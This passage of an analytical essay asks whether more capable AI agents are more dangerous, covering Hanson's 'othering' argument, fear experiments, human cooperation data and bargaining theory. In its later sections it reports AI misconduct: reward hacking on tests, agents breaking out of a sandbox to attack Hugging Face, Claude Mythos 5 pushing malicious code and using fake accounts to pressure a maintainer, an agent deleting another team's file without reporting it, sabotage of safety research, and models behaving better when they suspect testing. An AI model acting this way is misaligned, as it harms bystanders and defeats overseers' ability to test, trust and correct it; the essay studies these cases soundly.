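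Gallow warns against assuming that the downsides of gaining power shrink as intelligence rises, because a downside is whatever the agent dislikes, and we don't know what a superintelligence would dislike. The warning about downsides is fair, but an agent's chance of success depends on its abilities, plans and opponents, not just its tastes.

The calculation also leaves out scruples. Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank whatever the odds of getting caught, and he thinks most normal people would find ruling the world rather unappealing even if they could manage it. A better chance of success could persuade someone held back only by the likelihood of failure, but not someone who objects to the act or doesn't want the result. While failure remains likely, the two may behave in much the same way.

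## The view that unfamiliarity and uncertainty drive the fear

An agent that would never seize power can look just like one that is waiting for better odds, so people have to guess which kind they face. Robin Hanson thinks that when people guess about AI, they rely too much on an old fear of strangers. In his view, AI frightens people largely because it is different and they know little about it, and neither fact shows that it is dangerous.

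### Hanson on "othering"

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay in the online magazine Quillette, Hanson compares fear of AI to "othering", the human habit of marking out a group as dangerously different and treating it with suspicion or hostility. People who do this band together and stop trading, negotiating and sharing ideas with the outsiders, either because they expect a conflict or because they see a chance to dominate. Hanson thinks this usually leaves them worse off, since societies in recent centuries have generally gained more by trading with their enemies than by trying to control or destroy them.

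He blames the othering of AIs partly on prejudice against the idea of a metal mind, and partly on a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. Because nobody knows much about future AIs, people can imagine almost anything about them, and he writes that "our fears expand to fill the vacuum."

Hanson expects something close to ordinary capitalism. Many organisations would supply competing AIs, shape their behaviour to suit customers, and test them closely because the suppliers would be liable for any damage. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a company's owners, which are bad but seldom threaten the rest of the world.

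This forecast doesn't require AIs to be kind. Hanson points out that working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because they fear that one violent seizure would make it easier for others to do the same to them. AIs would have the same reasons to refrain.

Hanson's second essay, Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), argues that humans evolved to fear rivals living alongside them, and that this fear "grows with their strangeness and powers". Hanson thinks it is a mistake to direct this fear at AIs, because they will be our descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years most of what people have passed on has been culture, not DNA, and that we are now giving AIs our laughter, music, markets and laws. He compares fear of AI to a hypothetical ban on leaving Earth,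 meant to prevent people in space from eventually outnumbering and killing those at home.

Hanson's comparison of AI to descendants is less reassuring than he intends. Descendants can be dangerous. The Roman emperor Nero, for example, had his mother killed. It also makes sense to worry about an agent's character before it exists, because its makers have the most influence over it then. Natural selection may favour creatures that favour their descendants, but that doesn't mean people have to favour theirs.

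Hanson also names two causes of the fear, strangeness and power. He recalls that people were not much afraid of computers for decades, and guesses that this changed when recent advances made human-level AI seem real. By his account, computers were already strange before people feared them, and the fear came when computers became more capable.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the accusation as an argument:

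1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, or to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or have such values.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

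The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Hanson defends it by arguing that AIs will be more like us than worried people expect, and that future humans will be less like us.

Carlsmith thinks the first claim needs more argument. He doubts that AIs trained for the human economy will have human values, and he thinks Hanson takes it for granted that laws protecting people will still work if AIs hold most of the hard power. Retired people, for example, are safe despite being weaker than workers, but the police who protect them are workers too, and nearly every worker expects to grow old. No AI can expect to become human, so AIs would have less reason to uphold a rule that protects humans.

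Carlsmith is more interested in the second claim. Hanson argues that human values have changed dramatically over time, mostly through competition and circumstance rather than careful reasoning. He expects that even without AI, people ten generations from now will have values very different from ours. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they had time to reflect. On one traditional view, someone could have talked Aristotle out of defending slavery.

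If Hanson is right that our descendants will come to value things that seem worthless to us even on reflection, Carlsmith replies, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to try to influence future humans too, rather than a reason to relax about AIs. He is uneasy about this conclusion because it could encourage each generation to control the next, and he credits Hanson with noticing a real problem.

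The argument also fails to separate what causes a fear from what justifies it. Hanson has said that the best single explanation for why people disagree about AI is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". That is a claim about psychology, and it could be true even if AI is very dangerous. A person may jump away from a snake by inherited reflex, and the snake may still be venomous. Similarly, Carlsmith can show that some differences deserve fear without showing that those differences are why people are afraid.

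### Emulated brains

Hanson's Quillette essay on reasonable fears also discusses brain emulations, or "ems", which help separate ability from strangeness. An em would be a computer copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human, but it would be easy to copy, speed up and improve. Hanson expects ems to remain more cost-effective than other AIs at many important tasks for a long time, so minds of human origin would still do much of the world's work. He thinks this would undercut many fears about AI, at least for people who, like him, see ems as far more human than other AIs.

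Unlike any living person, an em could be as far beyond the rest of us in ability as advanced AI. A copy of a kind schoolteacher running at a thousand times human speed would do about 2.7 years of thinking every day, and there could be a million such copies. Someone who fears AI for its ability should fear these ems about as much as any other AI that could do the same things. If learning that they are copies of a kind schoolteacher makes the person less afraid, the fear was probably about strangeness or unknown motives.

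Most people would probably be only partly reassured. A million tireless workers would push down wages whoever they were copies of, and many dictators were familiar to their subjects. The reassurance might also fade. The teacher would gain a century of experience in about five weeks, and after several centuries and a few improvements her old friends might not recognise her. Ems are an imperfect test because the changes that widen the gap in ability would also make them stranger.

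### When uncertainty is a good reason for fear

Unfamiliarity can produce a bias, as when someone distrusts a machine because it is made of metal. Uncertainty about intentions is different, because people who can't rule out that a newcomer means harm have a reason to be careful even if they have no prejudice. How a fear responds to evidence helps to distinguish the two. Good evidence that a dog has never bitten anyone should reduce a reasonable worry about being bitten, but it may do little for a phobia.

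A well-known example of how much intentions matter comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who observed in 1995 that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones. He argued that this is because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not, and that friendship and enmity depend on what states understand about each other.

Some invented numbers show what this comparison requires. Suppose each weapon would kill 100,000 people, and a country that used any would use them all. Britain's arsenal could then kill 100 times as many people as North Korea's, so North Korea would have to be more than 100 times as likely to attack to be the greater threat. Suppose the yearly chance of attack is one in a million for a trusted country and one in a thousand for a distrusted one. Multiplying the chance of attack by the number of deaths gives the expected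 deaths per year:

| | 5 weapons | 500 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted country** | 0.5 | 50 |
| **Distrusted country** | 500 | 50,000 |

A distrusted country with 500 weapons is by far the worst case. Taking away 495 of the weapons would prevent 99% of the 50,000 expected deaths, and making the country trustworthy would prevent 99.9%, so there is no sensible way to divide the deaths between the weapons and the distrust. Likewise, when a capable AI system has doubtful motives, neither its ability nor the doubt can explain the fear alone.

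Wendt's example is about known hostility more than uncertainty, because Americans have had decades of experience with North Korea. A new country with 500 weapons and no history would be a better example of uncertainty. If a fair-minded observer thinks there is a 99% chance that it is as safe as Britain and a 1% chance that it is as dangerous as North Korea, the expected deaths are 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 50,000, or about 550 a year. The observer should therefore consider the newcomer 11 times as threatening as Britain, despite believing that it is almost certainly friendly. If the newcomer had only five weapons, the same doubt would add about five expected deaths a year instead of 500.

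However, the result depends heavily on the 1% chance that the newcomer is dangerous. If that chance were one in a million, the doubt would add only a twentieth of a death per year. Hanson complains that people who expect AI to kill everyone rely on the mere logical possibility of a sudden leap in ability combined with murderous indifference, and demand proof that it won't happen. He is right that a possibility is not enough. Someone has to argue that it is likely enough to matter, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability for AI.

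Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how states should act when they can't be sure of a rival's intentions. Shiping Tang wrote in 2008 that there are only two basic positions. One is that states should assume the worst, and the other is that they should not always do so and should try to reduce the uncertainty. Tang thought neither position follows from the other assumptions of the theories that adopt it. E-International Relations' *How Fear Shapes World Politics* associates the first with offensive realists, who expect states to seek as much power as they can, and the second with defensive realists, who warn that assuming the worst is itself dangerous.

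Assuming that every agent would attack given the chance leads back to the gap argument, because only an agent's capabilities would then make it more threatening than another. Britain's 500 nuclear weapons would worry the United States 100 times as much as North Korea's five. The United States evidently doesn't see Britain this way, although its long familiarity with Britain may explain why.

The second position is more attractive, but it requires some way of learning what the other side wants. Hanson's proposal to test AIs in unusual situations, especially for deception, is an example. A more intelligent agent might be better at recognising a test and giving the answer that its examiners hope for. A gap in intelligence could therefore increase the uncertainty as well as the harm that would follow from a wrong guess. (Uncertainty about strength is a separate problem, since two sides that disagree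 about who would win are more likely to fight.)

### Experiments on fear of machines

Psychologists have used experiments to try to find out which features of a machine make people feel threatened, but these experiments don't measure whether the machine is dangerous. Participants usually watch a video or read a short description, then rate how strongly they agree with various statements. They know little about the machine beyond what the researchers tell them.

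*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that best separates ability from appearance. The researchers showed 311 American adults a four-minute video, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. Some people saw Geminoid HI-2, an android replica of its engineer, with hair, skin and clothes. Others saw NAO, a humanoid robot that nobody would mistake for a person. In half the videos, the robot and the narrator said that new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the rest, they said only that robots could do these things.

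Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety, and how much they threatened human identity and uniqueness. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Outperforms humans | No comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to jobs, resources and safety** | | |
| Android | 4.88 | 4.33 |
| NAO | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| **Threat to human identity** | | |
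| Android | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| NAO | 3.65 | 3.74 |

Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superior ability by itself to make robots seem more threatening, but the effect depended on the robot. Superior ability increased the perceived threat when people saw the android, but made no significant difference when they saw NAO. The effect was modest, and with only two robots the researchers could not rule out other differences between them, such as how friendly or repulsive they seemed.

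Ability and appearance worked together here, much as weapons and distrust do in the nuclear example. But the more human-looking robot frightened people, whereas a simple fear of difference should have made NAO the more alarming of the two. *I, Robot*, a psychology paper that shares its title with Isaac Asimov's book, reports a similar pattern. Its three small studies of mostly female students compared pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots and androids. The more human a robot looked, the more it blurred the line between people and machines, and the more damage participants thought it could do to humans and their identity.

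Hanson could reply that looking human doesn't make something familiar. Hardly anyone has met an android, and something almost human may seem stranger than an obvious machine. This reply would save his explanation but make it harder to test, since both similarity to humans and difference from them could then count as strangeness.

Independence has a more consistent effect. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans videos of robots at work. People who heard that the robots could disregard human commands felt more threatened than people who heard that the robots could only obey.

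*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about a fictional AI assistant named Corion. In every version, Corion calculated, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. In some versions it could also switch itself on and choose its own goals, and in some it had feelings. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, although in the largest experiment it explained only about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. Feelings had this effect in only one of three experiments. Making Corion autonomous never increased support for banning advanced AI.

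Intelligence itself seems to matter surprisingly little to people's fear of AI. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, asked 300 Americans what they thought of AI and whether it made them fear for society. Fear had almost no correlation (0.05) with how intelligent people thought AI was, but it correlated at 0.28 with how autonomous they thought AI was and at −0.28 with how far they thought its interests matched those of humans.

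The near-zero figure may result from two effects that offset each other. People who considered AI more intelligent also tended to consider it more autonomous, which was associated with more fear, and more aligned with human interests, which was associated with less. The average participant also rated AI as roughly equal to humans in intelligence, so the survey provides little evidence about how people would react to a machine far more intelligent than they are.

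In the largest of Zhao and colleagues' follow-up experiments, about 800 people in the United States and China read about ShopWise, a fictional system that recommends products. On a seven-point scale, fear for society averaged 3.24 when ShopWise could act without instructions and 2.76 when it needed them. It averaged 3.48 when ShopWise served the app's developers and 2.51 when it served users. Whom ShopWise served made about twice as much difference as whether it needed instructions. This fits Wendt's view of nuclear weapons better than the idea that people simply fear the unfamiliar.

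Ability alone can still make people feel a more personal threat, to their status. Grundke predicted and found this effect in a doctoral dissertation on how people react to working with a machine that does job-related tasks better than humans. The tests involved 104 people and a NAO robot, then 589 people and a simulated AI. Unexpectedly, people who felt this threat more strongly were also more willing to interact with the machine, so they evidently did not regard it as an enemy.

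If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the fear, using AI should reduce it. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of European workers, found that those with more exposure to AI felt less threatened. But exposure explained only 0.2% of the differences in how threatened they felt, and the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for differences between countries.

The claim about uncertainty has somewhat better support. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2023 survey of 1,849 mostly young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Respondents who find it hard to cope with unclear or unpredictable situations were more afraid of AI and autonomous robots. The survey can't show that one causes the other. Even if it could, we still wouldn't know whether the anxious people were exaggerating the danger or the calm ones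 were underestimating it.

People's fears may be a particularly poor guide to the case the gap argument is about. The experiments suggest that even a very capable system would cause little alarm if it looked like a machine, followed instructions and seemed to be on its users' side. A capable system that wanted power would have good reason to give that impression.

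## Whether more intelligent agents behave worse: evidence from people and AI systems

People's fear of capable agents is poor evidence of how those agents behave, but researchers have also measured behaviour directly. If hostility generally rose with ability, the gap argument would gain a good deal of support, because more capable agents would tend to have both the motive and the means to do harm. Among people, hostility mostly falls as ability rises. Studies of AI models disagree, and a model's behaviour often seems to depend more on which company trained it than on how capable it is.

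### Cooperation among people

Researchers usually test cooperation in the laboratory with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A selfish player who expects only one round will defect. If the same two people play repeatedly, even a selfish player may do better by cooperating, because the other can retaliate in the next round.

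In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested participants' abstract reasoning, then had the higher and lower scorers play the repeated game in separate sessions. People therefore played only against others of broadly similar ability. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a pair could always expect to play about three more.

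The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With practice, the higher scorers cooperated almost all the time, while cooperation among the lower scorers declined. The researchers traced this to small differences in how people responded to a partner who had just cooperated, which added up over many rounds.

When the chance of another round was only 50%, the more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally. So intelligence seems to have helped people see when a small gain now would lead to a larger loss later, and not to have made them kinder.

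Garett Jones, whose work on national intelligence Patel relies on, had found a similar pattern in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008). He collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003 and compared the results with each university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average. This would be weak evidence on its own, because universities differ in many ways besides test scores, but it agrees with an experiment that sorted individuals by ability.

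### Crime

Crime is closer to what people fear from a hostile agent. Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström (2012) took the intelligence scores of about 700,000 men born between 1961 and 1975 from Sweden's conscription records and matched them with convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted.

Family background explains some of this. On the researchers' statistical scale, the association was −0.19 among all the men and −0.18 after they adjusted for the family's social and economic position in childhood. Between full brothers it fell to −0.10, so up to half of it may come from things brothers share. The rest could still be an effect of intelligence, perhaps because cleverer boys do better at school and have more to lose.

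Convictions are an imperfect measure of conduct, since clever offenders may be harder to catch. People with better options also have less reason to use violence. The results might differ for fraud or insider trading, because those crimes need skill and a position of trust.

### Why people are a limited guide

The people in these studies lived among courts, employers and neighbours who could punish them for bad behaviour. In the laboratory, their partners had the same moves and could retaliate in the next round. None of them was so much more intelligent than the others that retaliation didn't matter.

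That is a serious limit, because retaliation seems to explain much of the cooperation. If clever players cooperate because they calculate that it benefits them, the same calculation could favour defecting against someone who can't retaliate. The experiment with a shorter expected game is some evidence for this, since the cleverer groups lost their advantage when the future mattered less. A much more capable agent might have little reason to care about future dealings with us, and would then need some other reason to treat us well, such as wanting to.

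### AI models that think before they answer

More capable people cooperate more, but Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found the reverse in AI models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperated less than ordinary language models.

The researchers used several games, including a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their money into a common fund, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half of what they put in, so keeping the money pays better for each individual, although all four would double their money if everyone contributed. These are the percentages of 100 trials in which each model cooperated:

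| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning version | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 96% | 93% |

In all four families, models with reasoning cooperated less than models without it, but the size of the gap varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was 93 percentage points for Gemini and 4 for Claude. Claude with reasoning also cooperated far more than DeepSeek's model did without it, so knowing whether one of these models reasoned is not enough to predict how selfish it would be.

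Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups made up entirely of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but everyone earned less than they would have in a group without o1. The models behaved quite unlike the clever people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, who learned to cooperate. The comparison is not exact, because the models knew only that future interactions were uncertain.

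The reasoning models were selfish, which is different from being hostile. When another player had treated a third party badly, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender 98% of the time and o1 only 59%. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from cooperation and from enforcing it, rather than attacking anyone.

The experiment also tests deliberation more than ability. Li and Shirado cite an experiment by David Rand and colleagues in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time, though researchers still debate why. Pausing to think doesn't make a person more intelligent, so the more intelligent people in a group could cooperate more than the others even if each person cooperates less after deliberating.

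### Simulated nuclear crises

Players can't hurt anyone much in the public goods game, but they could in the 21 games Payne (2026) ran for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

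The models were very aggressive. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the options were concessions, starting with a minimal one, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen actions more extreme.

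The models also planned around each other's expectations, as a strategic threat does. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which made it look trustworthy. But once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions went further than it had announced.

Circumstances changed GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal while its ability stayed the same. It was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four, but it won six of the eight games with one. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenario may explain part of the change.

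Payne compared models from three companies rather than models of increasing ability, so we can't tell from his results whether more capable models are more aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 was the oldest of the three, yet it won the most games and used tactical weapons most often. The games also had no human players, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

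Aggression in a game is hard to interpret. Peaceful people launch missiles in board games, and a model playing an embattled president may be doing something similar. But militaries are already exploring AI for crisis planning, and a model used that way might respond to a real crisis much as it did to the game.

### Cheating at ordinary tasks

Models also misbehave when nobody asks them to play a ruthless character. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its makers did not intend, such as by tampering with the test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models reward hack during ordinary tasks.

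The test has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. It counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a line the agent should not cross, as well as fooling the scorer. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the rates:

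| | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The strongest models are mostly near the top of this table, among those that cheated least. Newer models also tend to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models with downloadable weights, which are generally some months behind the leaders, cheated more than the leaders did.

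However, models of similar ability can cheat at very different rates. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the benchmark index of the research group Epoch AI, but Fable cheated about five times as often. Chance could explain part of that difference, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same score as Fable, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

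A low cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks might also reflect ability more than honesty, since a model that can solve a task has no need to cheat on it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models that don't cheat on the standard version of a task may start cheating again on a harder one. If so, today's best models may look honest partly because they find Gray Swan's tasks easy. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks near the limit of its ability.

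### Conflicting results

Other studies of cheating that Rogero reviews have conflicting results. A report from the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. A test called ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Another test, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheat less.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no clear trend towards more capable models behaving better or worse. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. An automated monitor counted the cases of cheating and probably missed some, so the true rates may be higher.

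In another set of tests, AISI checked whether Claude models would continue sabotaging safety research when the sabotage was already under way. Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3%, Opus 4.7 never and Mythos Preview 7%. Even among these models from one company, the rate did not rise or fall steadily from one to the next.

Differences in training plausibly explain much of this disagreement, and AISI explains its own results on cheating this way. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model that cheats successfully without being caught learns to cheat more. A company that closes the loopholes, or penalises cheating when it finds it, can get a model with the same abilities that behaves very differently. METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its software tasks. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest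 rates in Gray Swan's test. The tests are different, but the contrast suggests that new training may reduce cheating within a few months.

Instructions and teammates can also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without warnings against cheating. Strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that models often copy a teammate's cheating.

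Greater ability could affect behavior and still be very hard to detect, because so many other things influence behavior too. When a company releases a more capable model, it has usually also changed the training data, the safety training and the rules the model follows, so comparing one release with the next rarely isolates the effect of ability.

Even if models cheat at the same rate as they become more capable, the harm from their cheating can increase. Rogero argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, even though the evidence on how often they cheat is mixed. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. A less capable model with the same inclination would probably have failed to get out.

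### Purposeful or random errors

Ideally, researchers would isolate the effect of ability by training models of several sizes in the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) comes close with the Qwen3 family, whose models share a design and have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper examines what kind of mistakes larger models make. A model that fails the same way every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose failures vary is more like a faulty machine.

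The researchers gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of error that stays the same on every attempt, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the mistakes are completely consistent and 1 when they are completely inconsistent.

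Researchers tested models on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more random their errors became. Even on the same question, a model's mistakes were less consistent when it happened to think for longer than usual, although it was right about as often.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors became more random or stayed about as random, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

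This would be fairly good news about strategic threats, since an agent has to stick to a plan to carry it out against opposition. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that is random, so it can rise even when the amount of random error falls. Suppose a small model has 60 units of consistent error and 40 of random error, and a larger one has 5 and 15. The larger model's error-incoherence is 75%, against 40% for the small one, yet it makes far fewer errors of both kinds. It would be better at carrying out a long plan, whether good or bad.

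The tasks also had correct answers that matched what training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models become more capable. Reward hacking is such a case, so their results are compatible with models that cheat persistently. They also say their findings make research on reward hacking more important.

### Mythos 5 and the problem of being watched

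Another serious incident occurred in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network, and had deliberately left them connected to the internet. In 122 runs with several models, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, with the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release switched off.

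In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that this did no harm in the end. But the behavior was far from random error, because Mythos 5 responded to a person's resistance by looking for a way around it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulations to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

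Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

Suppose, for example, that two models would both attack in 20% of runs when they think a situation is real and in 2% when they suspect a test. If the older model suspects a test in 10% of runs, it attacks in 18.2% of all runs. If the newer one suspects a test in 90% of runs, it attacks in 3.8%. The newer model looks almost five times safer, even though both are equally likely to attack when they think the situation is real.

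Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, though. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead. The same belief could make one model cautious and another reckless, so researchers can't simply discount good results or excuse bad ones when a model mentions being tested.

People could also still correct every model in these studies. AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, and a company can retrain or withdraw a model. A far more capable system might be able to prevent that, so its good behaviour while people could still correct it would be weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. A record of bad behaviour is no better a guide. Mythos 5 targeted a stranger's software while trying to pass a test, and a system that found the test easy would have had less reason to do so.

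## Whether unequal parties bargain or fight

A machine that people could no longer switch off might still lose less by bargaining with them than by fighting them. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are dangerous to one another because they are nearly equal. In *Leviathan* (1651) he observes that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining forces with others. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. If he is right, a large and obvious gap should lead to peace, because the weaker side has no hope of winning.

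David Hume considered a much wider gap in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He wrote that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no right to property. He thought people plainly had this relation to animals. He added that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over the peoples they called Indians, had imagined the same relation to them and abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them.

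Hobbes and Hume could both be right, because Hobbes was explaining why people fight and Hume was asking what the weak can expect when they cannot fight.

### The bargaining model

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way of dividing them that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of war on this idea in 1995. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to a conflict between people and AI systems.

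Suppose A and B are in dispute over a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything except a share d that the war destroys. On average, A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). A will therefore accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and B will concede anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from war, not what B would concede.) The divisions between those limits are the bargaining range, and its width is:

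[1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] − p(1 − d) = d

The width doesn't depend on p. However lopsided the odds, both sides can gain by sharing what the war would have destroyed. These are the ranges if war destroys a fifth of the pot:

| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | What B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.21 |

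A gap in power that both sides recognise therefore gives the weaker side worse terms without causing a war. If A and B had split the pot equally and A's chance of winning then rose to 90%, A would demand more and B would give it up. When Germany invaded in April 1940, Denmark surrendered within hours. It avoided most of the fighting and spent five years under occupation.

As A's chance of winning approaches certainty, the most B can keep approaches d. So a side that is sure to lose can still keep something if fighting it would harm the winner. Hume's creatures lack this protection because they can't make anyone feel their resentment.

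The model assumes that A wants resources and that the two sides can divide them. If A's goal required B not to exist, dividing resources could not settle the conflict.

### When the sides disagree about the odds

Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A will accept no less than 0.72 and B will concede no more than 0.60, so they can't make a deal, even though each would prefer a settlement on its own terms to war.

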